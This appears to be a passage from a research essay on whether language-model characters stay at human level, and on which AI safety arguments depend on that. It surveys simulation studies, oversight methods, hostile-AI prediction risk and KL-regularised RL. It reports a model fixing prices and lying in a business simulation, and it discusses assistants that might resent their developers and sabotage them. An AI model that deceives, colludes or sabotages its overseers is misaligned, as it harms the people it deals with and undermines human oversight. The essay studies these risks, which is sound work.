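| Speed of sound in air, m/s | 343 | 333 (884) | 348 (365) | 343 (0) |

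The participants that davinci played disagreed with each other, as people do. But we can't tell whether davinci had the right answers and was playing people who didn't know them, or lacked the answers itself. Its median was further from the truth than the real people's on three of the five questions, which suggests that at least some of the disagreement arose because the model lacked the answers. To settle this, someone would have to show that davinci gives the right figure when the speaker is, say, a metallurgist.

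Kang's Berkeley doctoral dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models* (2026), makes the general case for using base models to simulate people. It treats a base model as a mixture of the voices of everyone who wrote the training text. Post-training then moves most of the probability to one kind of speaker, a helpful assistant. Kang argues that many reported failures of language models at simulating people come from telling an assistant to play a person.

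The dissertation compares seven pairs of models, each before and after post-training, on five collections of conversations. One measure is *perplexity*:

- perplexity = exp(−average of log P(token))

where the average runs over the tokens that a real person wrote next. It is lower when the model finds human text less surprising. On conversations from Reddit, Kang's figures work out at a perplexity of 10.7 for the base version of Mistral Small and 13.4 for the post-trained version. For Qwen3-14B, the corresponding numbers are 13.3 and 86. A second measure compares a whole set of generated messages with a set of human ones, and gives 1 if they are indistinguishable. The base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on three collections, and the post-trained versions scored substantially lower.

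Another comparison comes closer to measuring how much a character keeps to itself. A model played a traveller with a private list of wishes who was planning a trip with an assistant. Human travellers mentioned about 0.9 wishes per message, base models 0.9 to 1.2, and post-trained models 2.8 to 6.6. When the assistant opened one conversation by asking how the traveller was, the person and the base model both said they were fine, while the post-trained model immediately asked for recommendations with outdoor seating and Covid precautions. Part of the difference in the counts arises because base models paraphrased their wishes, while post-trained models tended to repeat phrases from the list, which are easier to spot.

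Base models aren't closer to people on every measure. Kang also compared the order of conversational moves, such as requesting something and then giving information, in model and human conversations. Over sequences of three moves, the base version of Mistral Small diverged from people by 0.330 and the post-trained version by 0.346, while for Qwen2.5-14B the post-trained version was very slightly closer.

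These are good reasons to prefer base models for imitating how people write, but none of the measurements test whether a simulated person knows only what the real person knows. A base model could write exactly like a Reddit user and still give the melting point of aluminium when that user doesn't know it.

### Why does the knowledge get through?

Post-training rewards accurate answers, and models may keep giving them in every role, as when a model told to be a lawyer still answers as an AI. Aher and colleagues suspected this kind of cause and compared four versions of the largest GPT-3 model that presumably had increasing amounts of post-training. The number of questions on which the median simulated participant was exactly right, with no spread between the quartiles, rose from 0 to 4 to 6 to 10. OpenAI hadn't published how it made the versions, so other changes could have contributed. Three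 smaller post-trained models showed no such accuracy, presumably because they hadn't learned the answers.

The prompts may also include too little about the person. The model can infer almost nothing about what Ms. Huang learned at school from a surname and a title. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) supports richer descriptions, using self-reports from 1,052 Americans, but it checked the simulations against the participants' attitudes, personalities and behaviour in economic games. People describing their lives and opinions seldom list the facts they don't know. Thin prompts can explain Ms. Huang's answers, but not the failures with Harry Potter, the forecasters and the subtraction pupils, because those prompts did state the limit on what the character knew.

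The training text might also be part of the cause. People rarely write articles about things they know nothing about, and adults write most of the children in books, so the text contains few examples of ten-year-olds misreading a paragraph. This explanation fits the pupils well but not the forecasters, because everyone who wrote in 2022 was ignorant of the events of 2024, and the training text is therefore full of the kind of ignorance that Li and colleagues asked for.

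Post-training is probably the largest of these causes for the assistants people use now, since it is the only one that applies to all the cases. The evidence is still indirect, because none of these studies compared a recent base model, its post-trained version and the people both were meant to represent on the same knowledge test.

### What it takes to make a character ignorant

General advice to think harder does little. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on future events in the novels from 46.5 to 48.5 percent. Ahn and colleagues had much more success when they had the model first work out where in the books the event takes place. If the event came after the character's present, the interview prompt included a warning not to answer. GPT-4o's score on future events rose from 46 to 94.5 percent, although its score on past events that the character had witnessed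 fell from 90 to 83. Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, improved only from 44.5 to 55 on future events.

So GPT-4o could identify when the event happened and play someone who hadn't heard of it, but it seldom did both without help. When given a general rule about what Harry knows, the model still has to notice at each question that the rule applies.

Balog and Bakken instead had the model note down at most four facts from the text, then removed the text and asked the questions. Psychologists think an adult can hold roughly four items in working memory. The gap between the model's score and the real pupils' average fell from 28.5 percentage points to 3.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and from 28.7 to 12.9 for GPT-5.4.

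The simulated pupils had a similar average to real pupils but differed in which questions they found hard. The correlation in question difficulty was 0.90 between two groups of real pupils. Between real pupils and Llama 3.3 70B, it was 0.24 without the memory limit and 0.30 with it. Keeping four random facts worked about as well as letting the model choose which to keep, so the improvement came from having less information, not from choosing facts as a child would. Telling the model to be a below-average student was unreliable and had little effect on one of the two models tested.

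Other projects also build a character's limits into the system. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that designers specify exactly which concepts and strategies a simulated student can use at each moment, and enforce this with controls outside the role. *HACHIMI-II* (2026) has the model predict a learner's next action in the third person instead of playing the learner. StudentSim trains each simulator on a real learner's records. Even a character trained on the right people may exceed their level, since the chess program Maia plays better than the people it learned from.

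A character can have human limits by default when the text makes the speaker's ignorance obvious and the network has had little post-training, as in Pat's case. With current assistants, someone usually has to impose those limits. The most effective methods hide information or flag a forbidden topic, but neither works in every case. A program can delete a reading passage from the prompt, but it can't delete the outcome of an election from the network's weights. It can warn the character not to mention the outcome, which keeps the character quiet but doesn't remove the knowledge. To get a forecaster who really doesn't know who won, Li and colleagues recommend asking only about events after the training data ended.

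## Which safety arguments depend on human-level characters, and do they still hold?

If a model told to play a ten-year-old still understands nearly everything it reads, we can't assume that characters stay at a human level by default. Several AI safety arguments depend on some version of that limit. Some people argue that a simulated character can't do more than a person could, or that it will want roughly what people want. Others trust that people can check its work, or that dangerous projects need more experts than a wrongdoer could recruit. The Assistant's range and speed affect these arguments to different degrees, because each depends on a different meaning of "human level".

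### A character can do only what a person could do

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) makes an early version of this argument. It states that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, and that imitators that beat people typically do so by performing human actions faster and more consistently. The paper considers this limit a drawback because other kinds of AI would outcompete the imitators. Cohen and Hutter see a similar limit as a source of safety, because an AI that did something no human has ever done would be a poor imitation of a human.

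We can conclude that a character is limited to what one person could do only if "human level" describes its abilities in all fields together, and the Assistant isn't human-level in that sense. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) raises the same objection, noting that developers train a model on almost all sources of written text rather than on a single human. The paper adds that computers can search through possibilities faster than any person could, and that groups of people can share what they know only as fast as they can talk or write.

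The abilities of groups of people could still set a limit. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) try to locate it by asking how much useful work people could safely get from a powerful model that only predicts text, if they had it predict what humans would write. Their answer, which they call the "max human" level, is any task that a group of highly capable people could complete under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years.

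Most of what assistants have done so far is within what an excellent human team could do in five years. Three engineers could have moved Bun to Rust in about a year, and a company can match an assistant's range of skills by hiring a lawyer, a chemist and a translator. The Yang–Mills proof is a harder case, since even Witten's ten Balabans might have needed more than five years. But a limit this high gives little protection, because a character that stays below it could still do five years of an excellent team's work, perhaps in days.

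Hubinger and colleagues worry more about requests for work above human level. If someone asks a predictor for a text that no group of people would write, the predictor may infer that an AI wrote it. They compare this to the record of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the players were most likely human, but by 2022 at least one was almost certainly a computer. When the researchers had a version of GPT-3.5 write an article about the future of AI, the article ended with a credit to "an AI writer", although they note that the model's extra training may have encouraged this.

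A predictor that predicts text by an AI author might predict a hostile one, and produce what such an AI would write to manipulate its readers. This can be dangerous even if the predictor isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that it would be unwise to trust a human researcher who was trying hard to behave as a hostile superintelligence would.

Their examples concern the quality of a text, but its range could be a clue to the author too. By Bayes' rule,

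- odds of an AI author = (AI texts / human texts) × (P(this text | AI) / P(this text | human))

Suppose there is one AI text for every thousand human ones, and an AI is ten thousand times as likely as a person to write expertly about ten unrelated fields in one document. The odds are then 10 to 1 that an AI wrote such a document. This breadth is weaker evidence of an AI author if a committee could have written the document.

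Speed can also suggest that an AI wrote a text. A year's worth of research is less likely to be human work if it appears overnight, so Hubinger and colleagues advise making many separate, modest requests rather than repeatedly feeding a model's output back to it to get more work done. But if each request had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a hostile AI's text, a thousand requests would have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one such text. The total risk wouldn't grow this way if the model made every prediction on the same assumption about whether such AIs exist, because the requests would then all be safe or all be unsafe.

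Chat assistants don't follow the paper's main advice, which is to predict humans and avoid predicting AIs, because the Assistant is openly an AI. Hubinger and colleagues recognised that people would want assistants to be truthful about this, and suggested having the model predict a human pretending to be an AI, or having a second model reword a human's answer as an AI's. Developers have instead tried to give an AI character good values. If safety depends on those values, the Assistant's motives matter more than any limit on its ability.

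### Its motives are like people's

Marks and colleagues expect that when an assistant does something dangerous, the cause will be a familiar trait such as ambition, paranoia or resentment, rather than an alien drive. This doesn't require the character to be human-level in any sense. A shy person who could suddenly think a hundred times faster would still be shy, at least at first. Marks and colleagues predict human-like intentions, but say that how well the character carries them out depends on the network.

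Some of the evidence comes from a study of GPT-4o's internal features by Wang and colleagues, which Marks and colleagues describe. The study examined versions of the model that had become broadly malicious after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Strengthening or weakening the feature that most controlled this change made the misbehaviour worse or better. The same feature was active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. The malice therefore seems to have come from human writing, which gives investigators plenty of examples to study. Marks and colleagues caution that traits learned from human text may also be the easiest to find, so researchers could be missing others.

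Human motives aren't necessarily safe, and the same motives can do more harm in a more capable character. In a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 had to run a business for maximum profit, it agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Plenty of businesspeople have done both, but a dishonest manager usually runs one company. Copies of the same Assistant could run thousands, and they would probably share its faults.

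Cohen and Hutter's argument also relies partly on human motives. They say that very few humans would accept human extinction, even if they gained total control over humanity. That seems right, but it is a guess, because nobody has been in that situation. The training text can't show how people behave with that much power, and extinction is only one of the terrible things they might do with it. In the comments on *Just Imitate Humans?*, one reader was concerned that people, and therefore imitations of people, aren't safe in extreme or unusual circumstances.

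The Assistant talks to many people at once, usually forgets them afterwards, and works for a company that can rewrite its personality. Marks and colleagues worry that if the Assistant believes people have mistreated it, for example by making it do menial work it never agreed to, the model may portray it as resentful and even willing to sabotage its developer. No worker in the training text has had quite the Assistant's job, but the text describes many resentful workers as well as contented ones. Even if all the Assistant's motives come from people, we may not be able to predict which people it will resemble.

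The network might also contain motives that don't belong to the character. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of goal-directed behaviour in a chat system. Cohen and Hutter address one version of this worry, that a model able to imitate people making plans must contain planning machinery, which might start making plans of its own. They reply that such machinery needs to be given a goal, a set of possible actions and a description of what each action does. If the model uses it to work out how a person would manufacture computers, the result is a prediction of that person's plan, and nobody has shown why the machinery would carry the plan out. This reply is fairly convincing for a model that only imitates, but less so for one that developers have also rewarded for completing tasks, because that training directly favours planning that gets results.

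### People can check its work

Most methods of training assistants assume that people can tell good answers from bad ones, or can build a program that can. This requires the Assistant's answers to be human-level in each field, so that some specialist can judge them, and to arrive no faster than specialists can read them. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, answers were already arriving faster than specialists could read them, and people responded by reviewing less.

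The first condition can hold in every field and still leave no single person able to check an answer that spans several. Take the question of whether Finnish law taxes a particular solvent as a fuel. Suppose a reviewer catches 90 percent of errors in their own field but 20 percent in the other two, and that errors are equally common in all three. One reviewer working alone catches

- (90% + 20% + 20%) / 3 ≈ 43%

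of them. If a lawyer, a chemist and a translator each check their own part, together they catch 90 percent. But an answer can also be wrong because it combines three correct parts badly, and none of the three has the job of looking for that.

Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, propose a way to use specialists who don't know the full answer. A cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient may still be certain that the problem isn't the heart. In their method, each option in a multiple-choice question belongs to a different specialty, and a randomly chosen specialist says whether their own option is correct. The specialist usually says no, which rules out that option.

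These rejections are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right. Let K be the number of options and A the system's accuracy. A correct answer never matches the option that the specialist ruled out. A wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), because the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. The share q of questions where the system avoids the ruled-out option is therefore

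- q = 1 − (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and solving for A gives

- A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If a question has four options and a system avoids the ruled-out one 90 percent of the time, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70 percent. This estimate can be made without knowing the right answer to any of the questions used.

A rejection carries less information than a correct answer, so a tester needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many to get an equally precise estimate.

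| Options | System's accuracy | Rejections needed to replace 100 known answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 311 |
| 4 | 70% | 386 |
| 16 | 70% | 2,100 |
| 16 | 20% | 7,100 |

The method works best with few specialties and a system that is already good, and Yin and colleagues' results fit this. When a system sorted medical abstracts by type of disease, they estimated its accuracy at 68.8 percent from rejections and 70.4 percent from known answers. When it sorted Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, the two estimates were 10.8 and 19.4 percent on a small set of reports, and 26.6 and 21.7 percent on a larger one. They also used rejections to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three tests.

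The researchers simulated the cardiologists and financial analysts by generating the rejections from benchmarks with known answers, so these specialists never made a mistake. The formula also gives an average over many questions, which a developer can use, but a client can't tell from it whether to trust the answer about the solvent. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their framework may not fit open-ended problems at all.

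Another approach is to give the reviewer an AI assistant. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested this on tasks that specialists could do but that neither the participants nor the model could do well alone. Participants who could chat with the unreliable model did substantially better than either they or the model had done alone. This is encouraging, but the experiment is four years old and today's models are far more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people mostly couldn't tell which of the AI's claims were false, so an assistant might talk a reviewer into a mistake.

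Newer evidence is still limited. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) reviews several methods, including debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, and training that scores each step of a model's reasoning. It finds that the case for debate is still mostly theoretical. Scoring each step has worked mainly in mathematics and programming, where someone can often verify a step. According to the review, it is too early to rank these methods for agents doing real work.

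Mathematical proofs are the best case for checking because Lean can verify them, but Hubinger and colleagues note that almost none of the things people want from a powerful AI can be formally verified.

### Dangerous projects need a team of specialists

Some projects that could kill many people require expertise in several fields, which may be partly why they are rare. Specialists are hard to recruit for them, and each one might refuse or go to the police. If each member independently has an 80 percent chance of staying silent, a lone plotter's plan stays secret 80 percent of the time, but a ten-person group's plan stays secret only 11 percent of the time. Jones's work on the burden of knowledge suggests that this protection should grow as experts become narrower and teams larger.

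The protection depends on no one person having all the necessary skills. An assistant that answers at a specialist's level in every relevant field might let one person do without a team of specialists. The danger comes more from the assistant's breadth than from its ability in any one field, so a policy of testing only for superhuman ability in a single field could miss it.

The best direct evidence so far is reassuring. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomized trial of novices in a biology laboratory. Among novices with access to mid-2025 AI models, 5.2 percent succeeded on the main outcome, compared with 6.6 percent of those without access. A likely reason is that laboratory work depends heavily on practical skill, which a chat assistant can't easily supply.

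The trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit because success was so rare in both groups. Models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025, and there seems to be no comparable trial with 2026 models. Finally, the trial tested novices, and someone trained in only one of the relevant fields might gain more from an assistant's breadth of knowledge.

Developers' own assessments give some support to that last possibility. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model hadn't reached the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. If Anthropic is right, the people who benefit most already have money and some expertise, and beginners are a less urgent worry. However, Anthropic is assessing its own product,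 and outsiders can't fully check its judgements.

Computer attacks need no laboratory, so the need for practical skill offers less protection against them. In September 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and restricted access to its full cybersecurity abilities. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. As specialists become easier to replace, safety depends more on such restrictions and on the Assistant's willingness to refuse requests that a human specialist might have refused.

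### Is the premise good enough as an approximation?

People who rely on the human-level premise seldom claim that it is exact. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* suggests that imitators could help with research on making stronger systems safe. Hubinger and colleagues accept that predicting humans stops working as a safety method above the max-human level, but they think the first AIs that transform the world may still be below it and could help people prepare for the next ones. This use depends on whether a model's most dangerous abilities stay within what a group of people could do, even if the Assistant knows more than any one person. Recent results in mathematics suggest that models may pass that level in some fields long before others.

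*Just Imitate Humans?* defended imitations that copy human motives only approximately. An imitation that cared nothing for human life would be an extremely inaccurate model of a person, and smaller errors in its values didn't seem likely to end the world. The commenter who had worried about superhuman planning agreed that mistakes in imitation might be fairly harmless. Another reader argued that copying human values accurately takes a great deal of data about people, whereas an AI could be dangerous with only a rough idea of what people want, so the dangerous AI might come first.

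All of these defences are weaker for models that have had reinforcement learning. Developers commonly try to keep such a model close to the base model it started from, by training it to maximise

- reward − λ × KL(trained model ‖ base model)

where KL measures how far the trained model's behaviour has moved from the base model's, and λ sets how much that distance counts. In effect, the model may seek reward as long as it mostly does things that the people it learned from might have done. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, show that this safeguard can fail when the base model is a predictor, as it is for current language models.

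One weakness is that the KL term doesn't depend on how harmful a behaviour is. If the trained model always does something that the base model would do with probability q, the term is log₂(1/q) bits. For a one-in-a-million behaviour, that is only about 20 bits, which a large enough reward will outweigh. So two of the researchers who argue that a good imitator of humans is probably safe also warn that using one as the base model may not keep a reward-seeking model safe. Today's assistants have been trained both to imitate humans and to seek reward.
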